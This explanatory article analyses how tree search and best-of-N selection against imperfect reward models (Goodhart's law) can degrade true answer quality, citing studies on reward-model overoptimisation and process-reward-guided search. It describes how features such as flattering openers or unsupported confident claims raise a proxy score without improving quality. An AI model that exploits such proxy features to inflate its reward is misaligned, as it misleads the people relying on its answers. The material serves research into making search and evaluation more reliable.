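# Goodhart's law in tree search: why optimising a proxy score keeps degrading the policy after unwanted features are removed

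## What is a tree search over a proxy score, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

Tree search procedures build an answer in steps. At each step, a program extends several partial answers, scores them, drops some and continues the rest. Chess and Go programs work this way, and developers now apply these procedures to the output of large language models, especially in mathematics and programming. The program can rank candidates only by a number it can compute. Its designers usually care about something it can't compute, such as whether a proof is sound or advice is good, so it ranks by a proxy score instead.

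Goodhart's law is the observation, first made in monetary economics, that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for when someone optimises it. A tree search optimises a proxy score by keeping whatever scores highest.

### Policy, true quality and proxy score

The candidates come from a policy, the model that proposes actions or text, seen as a probability distribution over everything it may produce. In Go, an action is a move. For text, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) treats one reasoning step as an action. The prompt is then the root of the tree, and each partial answer, or prefix, is a node further down. A node has too many possible next steps to list, so the program samples a handful from the policy.

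True quality, q, is how good an answer is by the standard the designers care about. A program usually cannot measure q during the search (if it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, it would not need to search). The search instead maximises a proxy score, R, which the program can measure.

In board games the gap between the two is small, because the rules settle who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a chess, shogi and Go program that learned to score positions from finished games, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Most questions that people ask a language model have no rules that settle which answer is right. For these, R often comes from a reward model, a separate neural network that developers train to rate answers. *Enhancing Large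 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete response, from process reward models, which score each step given the problem and the steps before it.

A process reward model lets a program judge a prefix before the answer is finished. Some developers train it to recognise whether a step is correct, others to estimate how much the step contributes to a correct final answer. A search needs something like the second estimate, because it has to decide which prefix to extend. The estimate can be rough. Cinquin and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with its matching process reward model, and found that the score's correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

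### A running example

In this invented example, a policy can answer a question in three ways, and q and R both range from 0 to 10.

| Answer type | What inflates the score | q | R | Share of the policy's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 7 | 7 | 90% |
| B | a flattering opener | 5 | 8 | 5% |
| C | unsupported confident claims | 4 | 7.5 | 5% |

Without search, the output's mean quality is 0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 = 6.75. The opener in B and the claims in C are exploits, meaning properties that raise the proxy score without raising true quality.

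The flattering opener is easy to spot, so the designers delete it after the policy has produced the answer. This lowers a B answer's R from 8 to 5 but leaves its q at 5, because the flattery never contributed to q. The claims in a C answer read like ordinary content and no filter catches them, so a C answer keeps its R of 7.5 and its q of 4.

### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest search is best-of-N, which draws N complete answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If R comes from a process reward model, the program must first reduce the step scores to one number, for instance by taking the last score, the lowest, the average or the product. The search budget is the number of candidates or simulations that a search may use, so for best-of-N it is N.

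If N = 4 in the running example and the four draws are A, A, C, A, the program returns the C answer, which has a quality of 4, even though three answers of quality 7 were available. If one of the draws had been a B, the program would have returned it instead. At N = 1 there is no selection, so the average stays at 6.75. As N increases, the batch is more likely to contain at least one B or C.

Beam search scores unfinished answers, whereas best-of-N scores only finished ones. It holds a fixed number of prefixes, called the beam. In each round, it samples several possible next steps for every prefix, scores all the extended prefixes and keeps only the best few for the next round. Cinquin and colleagues used a beam of four prefixes and sampled six next steps for each, so a full round scored 24 extended prefixes and discarded 20. With a beam of one, beam search becomes greedy search, which commits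 to the best-scoring step each time.

Because the score now acts on prefixes, an exploit can decide the outcome early. If the process reward model rates a flattering opener highly as soon as it appears, prefixes of type B can push prefixes of type A out of the beam before any of them reaches the substance. The program never finishes the discarded answers, so nobody can compare them with the winner.

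### Monte Carlo tree search and the PUCT rule

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) returns to promising branches again and again and spends little on the rest. For each edge of the tree, which is an action taken at a node, the program stores how often it has gone that way and what average score resulted. It then repeats a loop, and each pass through the loop counts as one simulation:

1. Select. From the root, the program follows existing edges downwards, at every node taking the action with the highest selection score, until it arrives at a leaf, a node that it has not yet extended.
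2. Expand. It adds the leaf's children to the tree. In text, these are a few next steps sampled from the policy.
3. Evaluate. It obtains a score for the position it has reached.
4. Back up. It carries that score back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every edge on the way and updating every average. An edge with three visits and an average of 0.70 that receives a score of 0.80 now has four visits and an average of 0.725.

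Programs differ mostly in how they evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, takes a position's value directly from its neural network. The language-model version that Cinquin and colleagues tested has the policy finish the answer, then backs up the process reward model's score for the finished text. When the budget runs out, the program compares the edges leaving the root to choose an action. The AlphaZero search, as described in *AlphaViT* (2024), takes the action with the most visits, which may not have the highest average value.

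The selection score in the first step usually follows the PUCT rule, whose name stands for "predictor" plus "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". According to *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), Rosin introduced it in 2011 and David Silver's group refined it in 2017. At node s, the program takes the action a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

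where

- Q(s, a) is the average score of all simulations that took action a at node s;
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gives to a at s;
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken a at s;
- N(s) is the total number of visits to all the actions at s;
- c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts against the average score.

Q is higher for actions that have scored well so far. The other term is higher for actions that have high probability under the policy and that the search has seldom tried, since it shrinks with each visit to a and grows slowly when the visits go elsewhere. PUCT is a heuristic adaptation of the classical bandit rule UCB1. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) points out that UCB1's bonus grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the total visits, whereas PUCT uses the square root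 of the visits themselves.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, increases c slowly during the search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) start c at 1.25 and add a logarithmic term that reaches only about 0.005 after a hundred visits. They also rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen in the tree so far, because adding Q to a probability only makes sense when the two are of similar size.

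The running example shows how the two terms trade off. Assume that the first step of an answer already fixes its type, divide R by 10 to bring it into range, and set c = 1.25. Suppose the program has made 100 visits from the root: 80 to A, 14 to B and 6 to C. The selection scores are then

- A: 0.70 + 1.25 × 0.90 × 10 / 81 = 0.839
- B: 0.80 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 / 15 = 0.842
- C: 0.75 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 / 7 = 0.839

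and the next simulation goes to B. The policy gives A eighteen times the probability of B, and B's inflated average is already enough to offset that. If the program stopped here it would still return A, which has by far the most visits; a larger budget eventually tips the count towards B. True quality appears nowhere in the calculation.

Tree search helps a great deal when the score tracks the aim. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which chose its most probable move without looking ahead, reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program with search reached 5,185. Even a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

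Developers often train the policy on search results. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match the move probabilities that the search returns, and Cinquin and colleagues list several projects that fine-tune language models on high-scoring reasoning chains from MCTS. If the search selects something too often, this training can make the policy produce it more often.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

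The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its broader, best-known wording in a 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

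The 1975 version fits a tree search more exactly. The regularity is that answers with a higher R tend to have a higher q, which may well hold among the answers a policy ordinarily gives. The search puts pressure on this regularity by picking the answer with the highest R.

Neither wording explains why the regularity should collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

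- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in the proxy, like a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- Extremal: selection for very high proxy values leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person who relies on the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises the marks without teaching anything.
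- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that somebody is selecting on the proxy.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects, so they can arise in any search that keeps the top-scoring candidate. They differ considerably in how much harm they do. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple regressional model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. A candidate with a very high score then tends to be worse than its score suggests but still better than one picked at random, so the search is worth running.

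Causal effects arise when someone acts on the features that the score responds to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimising against that model then yields longer answers that are no better. A flattering opener works the same way in the running example, since anyone could add one to an answer and raise its R without changing its q. The paper expected no adversarial effects in its experiments, on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and it warned that its results might not carry over to models that can.

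The running example needs no such manipulation, because the policy sometimes writes B and C on its own. It also differs from the mild regressional case, where errors are random noise spread evenly over all answers. Here, R equals q exactly up to a score of 7, and the only answers above 7 are B and C, whose scores overstate their quality by 3 and 3.5 points. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, a form of the extremal mechanism in which the proxy relates to the goal differently above and below some threshold. A designer who checked R against q on a random sample of the policy's answers would find perfect agreement on nine answers in ten, but the remaining answers, which all score higher, are worse.

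## Why does a harder search make the winning score less trustworthy?

In the running example, the policy produces an answer of type B or C 10% of the time, but best-of-8 returns one 57% of the time because both types outscore A.

### The running example at N = 8 and N = 64

An A answer wins only if all N draws are A, which happens with probability 0.9^N. A B answer wins if the batch contains at least one B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. A C answer wins if the batch contains at least one C but no B, which happens with probability 0.95^N − 0.9^N.

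| N | A wins | B wins | C wins | Mean R of winner | Mean q of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 7.08 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 43.0% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 7.45 | 5.63 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 96.2% | 3.6% | 7.98 | 4.97 |

The winner's mean quality at N = 8 is 0.430 × 7 + 0.337 × 5 + 0.233 × 4 = 5.63. At N = 64 it is 0.0012 × 7 + 0.9625 × 5 + 0.0363 × 4 = 4.97, and 99.9% of the winners are B or C. The winner's score R rises steadily with N, but it overstates quality by 0.3 points on average at N = 1 and by 3.0 points at N = 64.

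Quality reaches its minimum of 4.91 at around N = 34, then rises slowly back towards 5. By then A hardly ever wins, and larger batches mostly replace C answers with the slightly better B answers.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a general rule based on the curve of mean true quality at each rank when everything the policy might produce is ranked by R. This curve determines the result of best-of-N at every N. If a search has already drawn N answers, the value of one more depends on how the curve changes near the top 1/N of the ranking. In the running example, the curve is at 7 for the lowest-scoring 90% of answers, 4 for the next 5% and 5 for the top 5%. Only the order of the scores matters, so B would do the same damage with an R of 7.6 as it does with 8.

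### When quality and error have equal spread

The outcome is less bad in the regressional case, where R is q plus a random error e. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate scores r, then by symmetry q and e each account for r/2 on average, so on average half of the winner's apparent gain is error.

The highest of 8 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. R has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 8 candidates has an average score of 2.01, made up of 1.01 of quality and 1.01 of error (both rounded). The best of 64 has an average score of 3.31, with 1.66 of quality and 1.66 of error. Going from 8 to 64 candidates therefore adds 0.65 to the average error in the winning score, but it adds the same amount to true quality, which keeps growing with N.

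If the spreads differ, quality's part of the gain is Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to normal errors that are correlated with quality. With a for the variance of q, b for the variance of e and c for their covariance, quality's part becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between q and R. It can be negative only if higher-scoring answers are already worse on average before any search, and Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming q varies more than e.

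The normal case is called "benign" Goodhart because true quality keeps rising even as the score becomes less informative among the top candidates. With equal, independent spreads, the correlation between R and q is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. A search can still use the score to find that top 1%, but the score is a poor guide to which of those candidates is best.

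### What it takes for true quality to fall

A harder search can find worse answers, as it does in the running example, only if the errors differ from those in the normal case.

The score's errors may have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the true quality of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, which has much the same effect as raising the number of candidates, N. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, mean quality grows without limit. If the independent errors instead have heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, mean quality returns to its level without selection, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. This happens because extreme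 scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors, which are equally likely for good and bad answers.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how quality changes as selection gets stricter. They let quality vary evenly between 0 and 1 and tried several kinds of independent error. With exponential errors, stricter selection raises quality up to a plateau, after which it has no further effect. With power-law errors, whose density falls as a fixed power of their size, quality first rises and then drops sharply, back to the average that would be expected with no selection.

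The drop occurs because, when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a threshold overshoot it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. A worse answer needs a larger error to pass, so among the answers that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher. With a passing score of 10 and an error density that falls as the error to the power −3.5, a worthless answer (q = 0) needs an error of at least 10, overshoots by 10/1.5 on average, and has an average score of 16.7. A perfect answer (q = 1) needs an error of only 9, overshoots by 9/1.5 on average, and has an average score of 16.0.

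El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that this reversal can begin once the selected fraction falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and quality over all candidates. For ρ = 0.99 that is 14%, so even with such a good proxy, picking the best of about seven candidates could be enough. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, though. When they gave both quality and error power-law tails, with the error's tail heavier, the harm appeared only when selecting about one candidate in four million, rather than near the one in 256 given by the formula.

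Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by sampling scores from two open ones, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The distributions looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result when they fed the larger model strings of random tokens. An optimiser searching for high-scoring token strings found only modest scores. They measured the tails of R rather than of the error, but it would be unusual for two heavy-tailed quantities to add up to a light-tailed one.

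Independent errors also cannot explain why quality falls so far in the running example. If errors are independent of quality, a better answer always has better odds of clearing any given score, so the winner can never be worse on average than an unselected answer, however heavy the tails of the error distribution. In the running example, the best-of-8 winner is worse on average than an unselected answer, even though no error exceeds 3.5 points. This happens because the errors fall on answers of below-average quality.

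Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because the reward models in their own tests seemed to have light tails. Text may earn a large error through features that people dislike.

The winning score can become less trustworthy even without an exploit that adds three points. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. It finds that when scores are normally distributed, accuracy can decline as N grows if the scores of incorrect answers vary more. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Of the answers that score above 1, 62% are correct.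 The share falls to 50% above 2 and 6% above 4. A search hard enough to find scores above 4 will therefore usually return a wrong answer, even though correct answers score higher on average.

The problem can remain even when errors average zero at every level of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors also have the same variance at every level, but have thicker tails for worse answers. Stricter selection then makes mean quality fall without limit. In a heavy-tailed example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality starts with a mean of 1 and cannot go below 0, and large errors occur mainly when quality is close to 0. As the score threshold m rises, the mean quality of the selected answers falls towards 0, approximately as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, mean quality is about 0.01 for b = 3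 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail lowers quality more in this example because a large error requires an even worse answer.

### How large a pool can a noisy score handle?

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how far to search with beam search. They consider n candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The correct candidate's quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and each candidate's score contains independent normal noise with the same standard deviation σ.

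The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which averages zero. The n − 1 incorrect candidates get one draw each, and the search only needs one of them to be lucky. The highest of their scores exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In their experiments, a beam of k prefixes produces k² candidates at each step, so the beam width can be at most the square root of n̂, rounded down. Numerical integration under the same assumptions gives the probabilities in the last two columns below.

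| Δ/σ | n̂ | Beam width | Correct candidate scores highest | A random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 76% (n = 2) | 50% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 71% (n = 8) | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 | 69% (n = 91) | 1.1% |

The limit grows very quickly as the scorer improves. Raising Δ/σ from 2 to 3 multiplies the limit by eleven, which is why Dalal and colleagues advise improving the scorer before widening the beam.

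Dalal and colleagues also state that beyond n̂ the search is expected to do worse than taking a single sample, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. If Δ were zero, the correct candidate would win with probability 1/n, the same as in a random pick, and any positive gap raises that chance. With Δ/σ = 2 and a pool of 64, nearly eight times the limit, the correct candidate still scores highest 38% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random pick. The limit is roughly where success stops being likely, and it is a cautious estimate because the square-root formula overstates the bonus (for 90 incorrect candidates it gives 3.0σ, when the true average is about 2.5σ). They add that search may still help beyond the limit, because a beam keeps several candidates and a pool may contain more than one correct answer.

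The assumption of exactly one correct candidate also makes large pools look worse than they are. When a search draws from a fixed policy, doubling the pool doubles the expected number of correct answers. If their share stays constant and the noise is equal, normal and independent, accuracy rises towards 100% as the pool grows.

So when a wider search does worse than a single sample, as it did in some of Dalal and colleagues' experiments with a poor scorer, the cause is probably something other than equal, independent noise. The scorer in those experiments was perplexity, which measures how predictable text is to the model that generated it. Perplexity may well systematically favour fluent wrong steps, which would be an error tied to a feature. The experiments can't confirm the formula directly, because Δ and σ are not observable and the researchers inferred suitable values from the results.

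### How errors add up over many steps

A beam search selects which prefixes to keep after every step and can't recover the ones it drops. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how likely a search guided by a process reward model is to lose its last viable prefix, where a viable prefix is one that can still lead to the correct answer.

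Their first theorem covers a single step of greedy search (a beam of one). For any cutoff score, the search must choose wrongly if every viable prefix scores below the cutoff and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. The probability that both happen is therefore a lower bound on the risk, and it increases with the number of non-viable candidates. In the middle row of the table above, with one viable prefix, seven non-viable ones and Δ/σ = 2, the lower bound is 12% and the exact risk under these assumptions is 29%. With a beam of two, the search fails only if at least two non-viable prefixes outscore the viable one, so the lower bound falls to about 5% and the exact risk to 13%.

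The second theorem also accounts for the policy. A step can also fail because none of the sampled continuations is viable. More samples make that less likely, but they also add non-viable candidates, each of which could score highly by luck. A weak policy makes both problems worse because it produces few viable continuations and many non-viable ones.

The chances of surviving each step multiply. If the risk of losing a viable prefix is 5% per step, its chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That chance is 82% with a 1% risk per step and 12% with a 10% risk. A scorer that looks reliable when checked one step at a time can therefore lose most long solutions.

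Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise shrinks, or at least does not grow, as the solution gets longer, because the final answer is closer and easier to judge. Later steps may therefore be safer than early ones, and the loss comes from the number of selections. How well the result applies to a real model depends on which prefixes count as viable. If the model can notice and correct a mistake, a prefix that contains a wrong step may still be viable, which lowers the risk per step.

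Search can lose a good prefix even when the score isn't poor, because the best answer may not look better than its rivals early on. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search that ranks prefixes by how probable the model finds them and uses a reward model only on finished answers. The paper constructs a case in which a beam of one drops the best answer with a probability of at least 3/4, no matter how many continuations the search samples.

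The same work contains the main argument for selecting at every step anyway. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. Only about one answer in a million is then right at every step, so best-of-N would need an enormous N. A beam search needs to find only one good continuation at a time. He and colleagues show that the amount of sampling their modified beam search needs depends on how hard each step is to sample, whereas for best-of-N these difficulties multiply across the steps. Their guarantee requires the correct prefix to be more probable than every other prefix, by a clear margin, at every depth. Whether stepwise search does better overall depends on whether it ranks prefixes well enough to keep the correct one in the beam.

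### Taking a maximum and taking an average

Monte Carlo tree search reduces independent errors by averaging scores. If 100 scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. A search that takes the maximum instead tends to pick up the largest of the 100 errors, which averages 2.5. The exploration term in the PUCT rule can also bring the program back to a neglected branch, so one unlucky score is much less likely to rule out a branch permanently than in a beam search.

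However, averaging does not remove an error that all the scores share. Every B answer in the running example contains the flattering opener, so the average for B stays at 8 however many visits it gets. As the program sends more of its visits to a node's highest-scoring child, the node's average also moves towards that child's value, so with a large budget the average behaves more like a maximum. Joo and Klabjan comment briefly that methods such as MCTS can help by reducing the noise, but that repeated selection will amplify any remaining tendency to overrate non-viable prefixes.

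Choosing the maximum over learned values can make an agent play much worse, as an experiment on Atari games shows. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to agents that already had superhuman scores, without training them further. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. An emulator supplied the exact frames and rewards up to that depth, and the agent's own value function estimated the rewards after it. The program then took the first action of the sequence with the highest estimated return. In several games the agents scored lower with the search than without it, sometimes no better than random play.

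In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to catch a ball. In one position, the ball is dropping and the paddle should go left, which is what the agent does without search. In training it had almost always gone left in such positions, so it had rarely seen the results of other actions and overestimated their value. A one-step search compared a realistic estimate for going left with inflated estimates for the other actions, and moved the paddle right. Over many games of Breakout, the one-step search chose the same move as the agent without search only 18% of the time. In another game, Frostbite, it did so 2% of the time.

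Unlike in the equal-noise model of Dalal and colleagues, the value estimates here are noisier for unfamiliar actions, so taking a maximum raises the scores of those actions more. This is enough to make a search do worse than no search, as in the example where the scores of wrong answers vary more.

The damage was often worst at depth 1, the shallowest search, where the agent's usual action has only one estimate and must beat the highest estimate among all the alternatives. According to Hallak and colleagues' formula, the advantage of unfamiliar actions before discounting grows roughly with √(d log A), where d is the depth and A is the number of available actions. They argue that discounting future values eventually outweighs this growth in error, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that happens only beyond a depth of about 50. For shallower trees, the more plausible reason why looking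 further ahead can help is that more of the total comes from rewards the emulator has computed exactly, so the search relies less on estimates.

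## How much harm has been measured when search is scaled up?

Researchers who scale up a search against an imperfect score often find no gain over a simpler search, and sometimes a decline. They find clear gains when the score is good. To detect harm, they need a measure of true quality that the search does not use. In mathematics this is usually an answer key. In other fields, researchers have used a second, larger reward model, or a simulated environment in which they define the true reward themselves.

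### Ranking finished answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a verifier, an early form of outcome reward model, to predict the label. At test time, the verifier's output was the proxy score.

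With 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model given one attempt. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that very large batches contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large solution-writing model with a small verifier beat a small one with a large verifier, which they took to suggest that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse cues.

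The decline began too late to matter much in practice, since 100 solutions already gave most of the benefit. The result covers one model size and one set of problems, and the verifier had trained on only 100 solutions per problem. The answer key is also an imperfect standard, because a solution with faulty reasoning still counts as correct if it reaches the right number.

Summaries and advice have no answer key, and human ratings of tens of thousands of answers are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The researchers used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

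They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-N, and the other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy itself towards answers with a higher proxy score. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised policy's output distribution has moved from the original one. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

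- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score later. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 and tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the policy's original quality at twice that distance. Past the peak, the gold score falls slowly as N increases, because d grows very slowly with N. If a proxy's gold score peaks at N = 1,000, where d is 2.4, then at N = 60,000 d is still only 3.2 and 91% of the maximum gain remains. By the formula, the gain would not disappear entirely until N reached about 50 billion.

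Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each training step starts from the previous step's policy. In these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A run that reaches its best gold score after 1,000 steps could therefore lose all its gains by about step 2,700. However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At equal proxy scores they looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

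Training the proxy on more data also reduced the harm, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so policy size made little difference to when further optimisation became harmful.

This design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself a reward model, so it misses any errors the gold model makes about what people want. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and share its general architecture, so they may also share some of those errors. Harm to human readers could therefore be larger than the curves indicate.

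Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and let the gold model judge up to 300,000 pairs. Their question was how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed gold scores, they prove that the gain over the original policy cannot exceed

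σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the search leaves available gains unused. Once K exceeds it, further optimisation can't add to the ceiling and may exploit the proxy's errors.

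More data raises the ceiling slowly because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, with both best-of-N and a second optimisation method, and it fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The formula has a plateau but no decline, so it can't be used to estimate how much a search loses by going too far.

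### Searching over partial answers

The experiments described so far scored only finished answers. A tree search also relies on scores for partial answers, and several groups have tested whether this improves results in mathematics.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a public collection of human judgements about solution steps written by GPT-4. They found it easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected this was because their own policy, a version of PaLM 2, wrote solutions that differed too much from GPT-4's. They replaced the human judgements with estimates of how often each step led to a correct answer, which they obtained by having their policy finish the solution several times from that step.

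With the new reward model, they compared best-of-N, beam search and a search that looks several steps ahead on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. How well each method worked depended heavily on the difficulty of the problem. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the policy solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best method for each level. At some budgets, this mixed strategy nearly beat best-of-N while using a quarter of the computation. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems, whichever method they used.

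The saving doesn't include the compute needed to estimate a problem's difficulty, which would take 2,048 samples in that set-up. The result still matters for interpreting other studies, because an average over all problems can hide gains at one level of difficulty and losses at another. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best method also depends on the reward model, because process reward models trained on one policy's solutions often misjudge another's.

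Cinquin and colleagues avoided that mismatch by using a matched policy and reward model. They ran each method on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored by the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, beam of 4 | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 samples per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy search, 20 samples per step | 71.2% |
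| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did slightly worse than best-of-8. The differences could be due to chance, but both methods generated considerably more text. Greedy search was also slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin, and sampling 20 steps at a time instead of 6 did not help.

Greedy best-first search did far worse. It always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at the first finished answer, so it depends almost entirely on comparing scores for prefixes of different lengths. A variant that favoured longer prefixes reached only 48.1%. Monte Carlo tree search, which here used only the scores of finished answers, had the best average rank of the tree searches. This pattern fits the finding that the reward model's scores are less informative early in a solution. The scores were also less informative on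 kinds of problems absent from its training data.

In 79.8% of cases, at least one of eight independently sampled answers was correct. Best-of-8 therefore missed a correct answer in its batch about 7% of the time, and a better score could have recovered those cases without more search. The study tested only one policy and one reward model. Branching added nothing to choosing among eight finished answers, but because that baseline was already a search, the study did not measure how much either approach improves on a single answer.

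Dalal and colleagues did make that comparison. They ran beam search with beams of one to four on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. A beam of one meant a single sampled answer with no selection. They tested three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scoring each separately with perplexity and with a process reward model called Math-Shepherd.

| Policy | Score | Beam of 1 | Beam of 2 | Beam of 3 | Beam of 4 |
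|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen | process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama | process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Mistral | process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

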